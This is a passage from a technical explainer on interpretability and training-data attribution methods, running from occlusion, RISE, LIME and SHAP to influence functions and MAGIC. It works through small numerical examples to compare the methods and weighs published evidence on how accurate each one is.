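"Not" scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and "good" scores 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. "Good" has a negative score because the model rates the text as more negative with it than without it.

The two scores add up to −1.1, but the output for "not good" is only 0.4 below the output for the empty text. Adding only "not" to the empty text changes the output by −0.1, and adding only "good" changes it by +0.4. If these effects simply added up, the output for "not good" would be 0.8. It is actually 0.1, so combining the words has an extra effect of −0.7. Occlusion includes this extra effect in full in both words' scores, so their sum counts it twice.

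The opposite problem arises when two parts carry the same information. Covert and colleagues point out that removing features one at a time can give each feature in a correlated group a score near zero, even if the group as a whole is important. The hospital tag and the line of scanner text form such a group.

For images, occlusion usually slides a square across the picture. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) compared several methods and, for occlusion, moved a 64-by-64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels across 224-by-224-pixel images. That gives 441 positions if the square stays inside the image.

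### RISE

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, hides many parts at once. A part scores highly if the output tends to be high when that part is visible. For an image, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a seven-by-seven grid and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, blending the edges between cells, and shift it by a random distance.
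3. Darken the image where the cells are off, and run the model on the result.
4. Repeat this with thousands of random masks, then average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to the model's output.

If mₙ(i) is the brightness of mask n at pixel i, N is the number of masks and p is the chance that a cell is on, then

score of i ≈ (1 / Np) Σ v(mₙ) mₙ(i)

The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable and helps avoid the erratic output changes that masking pixels independently can cause. The blended edges avoid adding sharp outlines to the image. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment, using 4,000 for one image classifier (VGG16) and 8,000 for another (ResNet50).

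For the four texts, RISE gives "not" a score of 0.25, the average of 0.4 and 0.1, and "good" a score of 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. These scores rank the words but don't show whether either one raises or lowers the output. Subtracting the average output when the word is hidden, which is 0.7 for "not" and 0.45 for "good", shows this by giving differences of −0.45 and +0.05. Covert and colleagues identify such differences as Banzhaf values, which game theorists developed to measure power in voting. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking when the masks hide each part independently with the same probability.

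### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a surrogate to the model's outputs on masked copies of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, usually used a linear surrogate, which adds a fixed amount for each visible part:

g(S) = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the parts i in S

The weight wᵢ is the part's score. LIME chooses the surrogate that minimises

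Σ π(S) [v(S) − g(S)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the sampled masks. The factor π(S) gives more importance to copies that resemble the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ controls how quickly the importance falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and in their experiments it limits the explanation to K parts so that a person can read it. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso and then fits their weights by least squares.

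Suppose the explanation may use both words, the complete text has an importance of 1, and each deleted word halves the importance. The best surrogate then gives "not" a weight of −0.57 and "good" a weight of −0.07. If all four texts are equally important, the weights become −0.45 and +0.05. The sign of the weight for "good" therefore depends on how quickly importance falls with each deletion, which the user chooses.

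No linear surrogate fits all four outputs. The one fitted with equal importance given to each output is off by 0.175 on all of them. For example, it predicts 0.275 for "not good" instead of 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result alongside the explanation.

Some other methods are special cases of LIME. Covert and colleagues proved that, without its complexity penalty, LIME produces Banzhaf values when it weights every subset equally. It produces occlusion scores when it uses only the complete input and the copies with one part missing.

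### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

For part i of an input, the Shapley value (its average contribution over all orders) is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out part i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Two words have only two orders:

| Order | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of "good" |
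|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The Shapley values add up to −0.4, the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty text. They split the joint effect of −0.7 equally between the words, whereas occlusion counts it twice.

The occlusion score and the Shapley value for "good" therefore have opposite signs, although both calculations are correct. The occlusion score measures the effect of deleting "good" from this text, which raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4. The Shapley value also includes the effect of "good" when "not" is absent. An editor who wants to make the text more positive needs the occlusion score, and would be misled by the +0.05.

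Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies Shapley values to the parts of an input. They considered every explanation that adds up one score per part, and showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The scores, together with the output for an empty input, add up to the model's output.
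- A part that is missing from the original input scores zero.
- If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

The proof takes v(S) as given. Sarpong and Commey point out that the proof does not specify what should replace the hidden parts, so the same model and input can have several sets of Shapley values.

*KernelSHAP* calculates Shapley values by fitting a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but without a complexity penalty and with the importance of each subset set to

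π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten parts, a mask that hides or shows a single part has an importance of 0.1, and a mask that hides half of them has an importance of about 0.0014. LIME's importance, by contrast, keeps falling as a mask hides more of the input.

The formula gives infinite importance to the empty input and the complete one, so the surrogate has to match the model's output on both exactly. For the two-word text, it must return 0.5 for the empty input and 0.1 for the complete one. Under that constraint, the best fit has weights of −0.45 and +0.05, which are the Shapley values. It predicts 0.05 for "not" alone and 0.55 for "good" alone, and both predictions are too low by 0.35. A surrogate with correct Shapley values can therefore be inaccurate on a particular masked input.

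For inputs with many parts, KernelSHAP fits the surrogate to a sample of masks, so its scores are estimates that vary between runs. Another approach is to sample random orders, as Data Shapley does. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than sampling orders to reach similar accuracy.

### Learned masks

*Learned masks* search for a small region that has a large effect on the output. Fong and Vedaldi introduced the approach in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). In the notation used here, the aim is to find the region S that minimises

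v(all parts except S) + λ|S|

λ sets the penalty for each part that the mask hides. The method avoids trying every region by letting the mask hide pixels partially and adjusting it by gradient descent. A further penalty discourages ragged masks.

The method searches for a mask that lowers the output, so to explain why "not good" counts as negative, we use one minus the sentiment score as the output, which is 0.9 for the complete text. Deleting "not" lowers it to 0.1, deleting "good" lowers it to 0.6, and deleting both lowers it to 0.5. For any λ between 0 and 0.8, the best mask hides only "not".

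A mask can also show which parts of an input are enough to preserve the output. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) looks for the smallest area that keeps the model's response above a threshold, which avoids setting λ. If the threshold for negativity is 0.55, "not" is enough because it gives 0.6 by itself, but a threshold of 0.8 requires both words. Deletion and preservation can therefore identify different regions, just as comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different explanations. Covert and colleagues add that methods which select a region tend to include only one of several correlated features, which may mislead users about the rest.

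Recent methods replace gradient descent with direct search, which needs only the model's outputs. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that raises the output most, scores highly on tests of faithfulness but can miss regions that matter only in combination. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, instead sample whole sets of regions of a fixed size, keep the sets with the highest outputs, and favour the regions in those sets when sampling again. They tested the method on hallucinated answers from two models that answer questions about images, and applying one such mask repaired 94.44% of cases for one model and 96% for the other. This is good evidence that the masks change the output, though an extensive search may find masks that work only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

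### Choices that a score doesn't show

A heat map or a list of word scores doesn't reveal how the method produced it. At least four choices lie behind it.

| Method | Typical unit | Typical replacement | Subsets tried | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Square patch | Grey or black | One part hidden at a time | Fall in the output |
| RISE | Cell of a coarse grid | Black | Random, with about half the cells hidden | Average output when visible |
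| LIME | Word or superpixel | Deletion or grey | Random, with more importance near the original | Weight in a linear surrogate |
| KernelSHAP | Any feature | Values from other examples | Random, with more importance for very small and very large subsets | Estimated Shapley value |
| Learned masks | Pixel, with smooth edges | Blur | Chosen by optimisation | One region |

The choice of *unit* limits what an explanation can show. If "not good" is a single unit, it scores −0.4 and the disagreement over "good" disappears. For images, LIME uses *superpixels*, connected patches of similar pixels, which may not follow the boundaries of what the model responds to. For text, LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one unit with one score. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No set of superpixels explains that label, because the tone covers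 the whole picture.

The *replacement value* can matter just as much. Suppose masking "good" meant replacing it with "bad", and the model gave "not bad" 0.7. The occlusion score of "good" would double from −0.3 to −0.6. Some replacements also leave part of the original information in place. For example, blurring a photograph doesn't remove a large object such as a mountain. Descriptions of the replacement value differ even for a single method, LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues describe grey superpixels, while Lundberg and Lee describe superpixels filled with an average of neighbouring pixels.

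Masked values are often replaced with zero, but zero may not mean "absent". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, applied to a man. If the data record men as 0, replacing gender with zero changes nothing, so gender scores 0. If they record men as 1, an equivalent model makes the same prediction, but gender scores −10. Replacing gender with its average removes this discrepancy for linear models, but the average is part male and part female, a value that never occurs in the data.

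The methods also differ in which output they measure. Most use the probability of a class, but some use the model's loss. If "not good" comes from a review whose correct label is negative, deleting "not" makes the prediction worse. A loss-based score can therefore count "not" as helpful, even though the word lowers the sentiment score.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

A fixed replacement value is often arbitrary, so SHAP usually averages the output over many values from the data. *Marginal replacement* draws the hidden features from the data without regard to the visible ones. *Conditional replacement* draws them only from cases that match the visible ones. If X is a random example from the data and x is the input being explained,

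marginal: v(S) = average of f(visible features from x, hidden features from X)

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over examples whose features in S match x

Suppose half of the X-rays have both a hospital tag and a line of scanner text, and the other half have neither, so the two features are correlated. The classifier ignores the text. Its output is 0.9 with a tag and 0.1 without one. For an X-ray with both, the averages are:

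| Visible features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Text only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tag only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two columns differ only when the text alone is visible. Marginal replacement then adds a tag half the time, while conditional replacement always adds one, because every X-ray with the text also has a tag. The marginal Shapley values are 0.4 for the tag and 0 for the text, while the conditional values are 0.2 for each.

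Conditional replacement thus gives credit to a feature that the classifier doesn't use. If a hospital covered the text because of its score, the output would stay the same. Marginal replacement avoids this error, but it runs the classifier on X-rays that have the text but no tag, which never occur in the data.

Researchers disagree about whether to prefer conditional or marginal replacement. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional replacement hides features in a way consistent with both the laws of probability and the real distribution of the data. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute in which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended marginal replacement for almost every use, arguing that conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that marginal replacement tests a model on inputs it would never receive.

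Marginal replacement suits questions about what the model computes, and conditional replacement suits questions about what the visible features indicate about its output. Even marginal replacement measures only the effect of changing the numbers that enter the model. Chen and colleagues explain that it doesn't measure the effect of changing the things in the world that those numbers represent.

The name "SHAP" is used for scores calculated with either conditional or marginal averages. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, but simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which makes the conditional averages equal to marginal ones. KernelSHAP still usually uses marginal averages. Conditional averages are harder to estimate because a dataset may contain no other example that matches many visible features at once. Researchers therefore train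 an extra model, either to generate plausible values for the hidden features or to predict the average output directly. Errors in that model affect the scores.

### Cost in model calls

For most of these methods, nearly all the computation goes into running the model on masked inputs.

| Method | Runs of the model for one explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One per part, plus the original | 50 for a seven-by-seven grid |
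| RISE | One per mask | 4,000 to 8,000 in the original experiments |
| LIME | One per masked copy | 5,000 in one of the original timings |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d with a fixed replacement value | About a million for 20 parts |
| KernelSHAP | Number of masks × number of replacement samples | 200,000 for 2,000 masks and 100 samples |
| Learned mask | One forward and one backward pass per optimisation step | Depends on the number of steps |
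| Greedy search | d(d + 1)/2 for a full ranking | 2,080 for 64 regions |

The time this takes depends on the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 masked copies. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a large image classifier of the time, took about ten minutes.

Knowing the model's structure can reduce the computation needed. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values without going through every subset, by following the branches that each subset would take. For neural networks, developers can train a second network to produce the explanations. Zhang and colleagues describe masking models that are trained once on many inputs and then produce a mask for a new input in a single pass. Because the mask is a prediction, it can be wrong about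 the model it is supposed to explain.

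## Do influence scores predict what happens when training data is removed?

Researchers can check an influence score by removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the measured change with the predicted one. The influence function ranked all four removals correctly in the one-parameter model trained on 0, 2, 4 and 10, but neural networks usually violate its assumptions. Since 2020 researchers have argued about how inaccurate this makes the scores and whether retraining is a fair test.

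### Tests on small and large networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence functions on networks of increasing size. They started with an iris-flower classifier small enough that they could calculate the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of removing training data was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

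For each image classifier, they then took the test image with the highest loss as the query and checked the 40 training images with the most influence on it. The table lists the networks from shallowest to deepest, and all of them used weight decay.

| Network | Rank correlation, handwritten digits (MNIST) | Rank correlation, photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | Not tested |
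| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The results also depended on the test image chosen. For one with a typical loss, ResNet-50's correlation on the photographs was only 0.09. Weight decay had been essential for the flowers, but removing it raised ResNet-18's correlation on the photographs from 0.42 to 0.69.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both queries Basu and colleagues tried. But the measured effects were doubtful. To measure an effect, the researchers removed an image and trained the finished network for two more passes through the data. Two more passes with every image still in place changed the loss on one query by 0.679, so the extra training could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

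In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the flower experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth, and they suggest that the earlier trend came from too few repetitions. But they retrained and scored only the last layer, so their result is weak evidence about what happens when every layer can change. The two groups agree about larger networks, since in the later tests on digits and photographs only the smallest network had a significant correlation.

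Epifano and colleagues also criticised the test itself. They showed two sets of predictions that each had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the measured effects, although one set followed the measurements closely apart from scale and the other was far off. They also doubted the common shortcut of retraining from the finished parameters instead of from scratch. During this extra training, the query's loss settled smoothly for the flowers but jumped sharply for the digits, a sign that the digit network had left the minimum where training had ended.

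They conclude that the poor results don't show the explanations to be inaccurate, because the tests were flawed. That is fair, and the ImageNet result in particular is weak evidence either way. But flawed tests also give no reason to trust the scores, and someone who relies on an explanation needs evidence that it is right.

### Five sources of mismatch

In 2022, Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between the predicted and actual effects of removing training data into five parts and measured each one.

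| Source | What happens in retraining | What the influence function does |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Training starts from the original random parameters | Starts from the finished parameters |
| Proximity | The parameters can move any distance | Uses damping, which penalises movement |
| Non-convergence | Training keeps improving the fit to the remaining data | Treats the finished model as already optimal |
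| Linearisation | The parameters follow the real loss surface | Extends a straight line |
| Solver error | No equivalent | Calculates the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately |

The *warm-start gap* arises because a neural network can fit its data in many ways, and the starting point affects which fit training finds. Suppose a classifier with parameters *a* and *b* adds *a* to the severity score if the lung is cloudy and *b* if the X-ray has a hospital tag. Its training set contains two X-rays of cloudy lungs. The correct score is 1 for the X-ray without a tag and 3 for the one with a tag. Training from zero gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so a healthy lung with a tag scores 2.

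If we delete the tagged X-ray and train again from zero, b never changes, so the healthy lung scores 0. If we delete it and continue training from the finished parameters, they don't change because the classifier already fits the remaining X-ray perfectly, so the healthy lung still scores 2. The influence function also predicts no change, because an example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero. The tagged X-ray therefore gets an influence score of zero, even though the classifier learned to use the tag only from that image.

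The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which keeps the parameters near their trained values.

The *non-convergence gap* appears when developers stop training early. Suppose they stop the one-parameter model at 3, before it reaches the mean of 4. Continuing without the example 10 would lower it to 2, a fall of 1. Continuing with all the data would raise it to 4, so removing the example makes a difference of 2. Bae and colleagues argue that the influence function is more useful than retraining in this respect, because it excludes the effect of the extra training. Basu and colleagues saw the loss change on ImageNet even when no image was removed, which supports this argument.

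To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of several models. They changed the retraining procedure step by step until it matched what the influence function assumes, and recorded how far the model's outputs moved at each step. In logistic regression, all five parts were small. In neural networks, the first three were the largest, and in a small language model, non-convergence was the largest of all. Linearisation and solver error were usually at least ten times smaller, though linearisation error rose sharply when they removed more examples at once.

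### What influence functions approximate

If the first three parts aren't counted as errors, what remains is the quantity that influence functions do approximate. Bae and colleagues call it the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, z the removed example and N the number of training examples. The PBRF is the set of parameters θ that minimises

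average of D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D measures how far the new outputs on the training data have moved from the old ones. For the usual loss functions, this amounts to replacing the correct labels with the finished model's predictions, so that model counts as optimal even if training stopped early. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third is the damping penalty.

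For squared error, D is half the squared difference between the outputs. If we remove the example 10 from the one-parameter model's training data and set λ to 1, the PBRF is 3.14. The damped influence function gives an estimate of 3.25, which is close to the PBRF but far from the 2 we get by retraining.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence function's predictions and three measured quantities.

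| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These correlations are imprecise because they come from so few deletions, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large and consistent to be chance. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind.

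The method's usefulness depends on the question being asked. The PBRF describes how the trained model would change if we pushed it to do worse on one example while changing its other predictions as little as possible. That can be enough for finding mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues showed, because the search needs only a useful ranking. Engineers can also use the PBRF as a fixed target when improving their approximations.

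The PBRF is a weaker basis for claims about where a behaviour came from. In the hospital tag example, the PBRF, like the influence function, assigns no effect to the tagged X-ray, yet the classifier would never have learned to use the tag without it. The high correlations in the last column are also less impressive than they look, because Bae and colleagues built three of the influence function's own assumptions into the PBRF. Agreement between the two shows that the remaining approximations are good, but not that those assumptions suit an explanation.

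Investigators should therefore describe such a score as the finished model's sensitivity to an example. They need other evidence to say that the output would have been different without that example.

### Randomness in training

Even retraining from scratch doesn't give a single correct answer, because two runs on the same data produce different models. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often this variation hides the leave-one-out effect. They used training sets of 150 handwritten digits and 500 photographs, small enough to test every pair of a training image and a test image. They trained ten networks on each full dataset and ten more on each version with one image removed, and kept the last five checkpoints of each network.

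For every pair they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an average effect at least as large as the measured one if the true effect were zero. Researchers usually want this to be below 0.05. When each run started from new random parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. When every run started from the same parameters and only the order of the examples varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. The starting parameters therefore caused more of the variation than the order did. Results were noisier for larger networks. A vision transformer had an average p-value of 0.79 on the digits, even with the same starting parameters in every run.

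These numbers probably understate the noise, because the test treats 2,500 differences between models as independent measurements although they come from only 100 checkpoints. This makes effects look more certain than they are. Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with a consistent effect, and they recommend using influence scores only for those. Finding these pairs requires repeated retraining, which influence methods are meant to avoid.

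Gradient similarity, with the gradients scaled to length one, was suspiciously stable, giving nearly the same score in every run even for pairs whose real effect varied between runs. Its average p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.33 for the measured effects. None of the methods' average scores correlated with the measured leave-one-out effects. The average scores did correlate with the effect of one extra training step on the example, which fits Bae and colleagues' view that these methods describe small changes to a finished model.

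Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express the limit that randomness imposes as a sum. For a prediction of a model's output after some data have been removed, averaging over training runs gives

average of (prediction − output)² = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output

A better method can reduce only the first term. If half the runs give a probability of 0.6 and half give 0.8, the best possible prediction is 0.7, which is off by 0.1 on every run. That error doesn't come from the data, so no score for training examples can account for it.

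### The average model and this model

Researchers have responded to this limit in two ways. One is to make predictions about the whole range of models that training could produce. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as a random draw from a distribution of models. Removing an example changes that distribution, and a score can describe the change in its average, spread or overall shape.

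Removing a training example can greatly change a model's outputs without changing their average across training runs. Suppose every run on the full data gives a tagged X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.7. Without one training image, half the runs give 0.5 and half give 0.9. The average is still 0.7, so a score based on averages is zero, but the patient's diagnosis would now depend on which run produced the model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in an artificial regression task, where removing one point shifted the average only modestly but made the outputs much more variable. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose training images whose removal should make the output vary less from run to run, and retraining confirmed that it did.

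They also defend the leave-one-out effect, which they call noisy rather than broken. A low correlation may mean only that too few models were retrained, and the number needed can be very large. If removing an example shifts the average output by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, measuring that shift with a standard error half its size would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Removing larger groups produces an effect that is easier to detect, but it no longer tests the score of any single example.

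The other response is to hold the random choices fixed, which Ilyas and Engstrom call *single-model attribution*. They keep the same starting parameters and order of examples, so the output depends only on the data. The variance in the equation above is then zero, and a perfect prediction becomes possible.

A doctor who asks why the hospital's current classifier gave a diagnosis needs scores for that particular model. An engineer who wants to know whether cleaning the data would fix the next version needs scores averaged over several training runs, because the next version will start from different random parameters. Accurate single-model scores can also answer the engineer's question if they are averaged over several random starts, but an average can't answer the doctor's question because it doesn't show what happened in one run.

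### Differentiating through the training run

Single-model attribution needs a way to follow an example's effect through training. *Unrolled differentiation* does this by treating training as one long calculation and finding its derivative with respect to each example's weight. A change made at one step alters the parameters, which changes the gradients at every later step. For plain gradient descent, the shift in the parameters follows the rule

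shift after a step = (I − ηH) × shift before the step + direct effect of the example in this step

where η is the step size and H is the Hessian of the loss on the examples used in that step. Steps in directions of high curvature shrink the earlier shift the most.

The earlier one-parameter model starts at 0 and moves halfway to each of the examples 0, 2, 4 and 10 in turn, reaching 0, 1, 2.5 and finally 6.25. The example 2 moved the parameter up by 1, and each of the two later steps halved that shift, leaving 0.25. Without that example, the model does end at 6 instead of 6.25.

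The query, which has the value 1, shows why the later steps matter. TracIn gave the example 2 a positive score of 0.5, but the example left the final parameter slightly further from 1. Unrolled differentiation predicts that removing the example would lower the query's final loss by 1.31, and the true fall is 1.28. TracIn correctly describes the training step on that example, but its score has the wrong sign for the effect of removal.

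Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that if training runs long enough with shrinking steps and settles at a local minimum, the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function, apart from a part that lies in flat directions of the loss. The proof needs several technical conditions but not strong convexity, so it helps explain why influence functions sometimes work on networks that violate their original assumptions. In a regression task with a small neural network, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9 late in training. But many real training runs stop well before settling at a minimum, and the two methods can then differ.

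### MAGIC

Until recently, differentiating through a long training run took too much memory or computation, so researchers approximated the result. *MAGIC* calculates the derivative exactly by working backwards from the query:

1. Record enough of the training run to reproduce the parameters and the batch of examples at every step.
2. Calculate the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
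3. Go back one step. Calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the query's loss through this step, and then find the loss's derivative with respect to the parameters before the step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

MAGIC scores every training example in one backward pass. To save memory, it keeps only a few copies of the parameters and recalculates the others as needed. In practice, the pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

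Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained the model with the same random choices and compared the query's loss with each method's prediction. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the photographs removed, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96, and earlier methods scored about 0.25. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the right size, whereas the researchers had to rescale the other methods' predictions to plot them on the same graph.

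These are by far the strongest results for predicting the effects of removal in neural networks, and they show that earlier methods scored poorly largely because of their approximations. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because TRAK averages over several models and is designed to predict the average result. The score of 0.96 also isn't comparable with LDS values lowered by training noise.

MAGIC's accuracy depends on several conditions:

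- **Fixed randomness.** The scores describe one run. Calculating them requires the training data, their order and the exact training procedure, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial model.
- **Smooth training.** A small change in an example's weight must cause only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures don't satisfy this, and adapting them can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.
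- **Small removals.** MAGIC still extends a straight line from the full dataset, and its accuracy falls as the share of removed data grows towards 20%.
- **One pass per query.** Explaining a thousand outputs takes a thousand passes. For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC was much faster than TRAK and EK-FAC, but their cost hardly grows with the number of queries.

An exact derivative can also fail to predict the effect of removing an example completely. In the hospital-tag example, giving the tagged X-ray slightly less weight changes nothing after long training, because the classifier still fits it perfectly. The derivative is therefore zero, although deleting the image changes the healthy lung's score from 2 to 0. The high LDS values show that such cases don't dominate when researchers remove random examples from these models' training data, but they don't guarantee that any one example's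 score is right.

### Fewer passes for many queries

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) presents a way to estimate influence scores for many queries using fewer passes than there are queries. One backward pass can handle a weighted sum of several queries' losses, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. However, this gives each training example only a combined score. If an example scores 3 for the sum of two queries, its separate scores could be 3 and 0, or 1 and 2. The method estimates the separate scores by choosing the combinations carefully and pairing each backward pass with a forward one.

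They tested 500 queries on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on a 92-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on short stories. The table gives the LDS of their better method for this purpose, *SPELL*, with 1% of the training data removed.

| Backward passes for 500 queries | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC, exact derivatives) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

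SPELL beat every other practical way of using the same number of passes, but it lost most of MAGIC's accuracy. Better combinations would recover only a little of it, since 50 passes reached only 0.39 on the image classifier even when the researchers chose the combinations using the exact scores. The scores for different queries seem to have too little in common for a few passes to capture them all.

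Their other method, *MAGE*, minimises the total squared error in the scores. With 100 passes on the image classifier, its relative error was 0.16, against 0.78 for SPELL, but its LDS was lower than SPELL's, at 0.34. A few queries with very large scores dominate the total error, whereas the LDS counts every query equally. MAGE is therefore better for finding which data affect the model most overall, and SPELL is better for explaining many individual outputs.

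### The wrong optimiser

Methods that follow the training run also have to use the right rule for updating the parameters. Many assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW. This optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter. A training example therefore affects later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters.

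Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They trained models with AdamW and removed one example from a single training step, leaving the rest of the run unchanged. They compared the measured effects with the predictions of two methods. One method assumes plain gradient descent, and the other, *AdamW-influence*, accounts for the running averages. The table shows the rank correlations for two language models.

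| Model and training data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Accounting for the optimiser roughly doubled the correlation in most of these cases. The remaining error came mainly from the straight-line approximation. It grew with the *learning rate*, the overall size of the steps, because larger steps are harder to approximate. It also grew with the length of training after the example's step, because errors build up. In a small image network at the highest learning rate tested, the correlation was only 0.09 even after accounting for the optimiser. But for examples the network saw in the last few steps, the ranking was almost perfect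 at every learning rate.

Because the scores are accurate for recent examples but poor for early ones, an investigator might wrongly dismiss data from the start of training. The scores work best with low learning rates and short runs, which developers often use for fine-tuning, but training a model from scratch usually involves higher rates and far more steps. Deng and colleagues tested models with up to about a billion parameters, so it is unknown how quickly accuracy falls during the training of much larger ones.

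Their results don't measure MAGIC's accuracy, because MAGIC's backward pass includes the optimiser's running averages and its tests removed sets of examples from the whole run instead of one example from one step. MAGIC uses the same straight-line approximation, so it also needs smooth training.

Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that uses data from the original run to estimate the error for each example, without retraining. In tests on two small image networks, the rank correlation between the estimated and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. An investigator could use such an estimate to set aside the scores most likely to be wrong, which can't be identified from the scores alone.

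## Do the examples ranked as influential contain what a language model learned?

Researchers who calculate influence scores for large language models can seldom check them by retraining, because retraining takes too much compute. Instead, they usually read the top-ranked training examples and judge whether these look relevant. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", they expect to find passages about France and its capital.

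A method can return examples that look relevant without predicting what removing them would do. A word search can find passages about Paris without any access to the model, and deleting those passages from the training data may change nothing if thousands of others state the same fact. An accurate influence method might rank highly a list of European cities that helped the model learn to put a city's name after "capital". Deleting that list could lower the probability of "Paris", yet a reader might dismiss it as noise. Examples show what a model learned only if they affect its output and a person can see what they contributed.

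### Stating a fact and changing the answer

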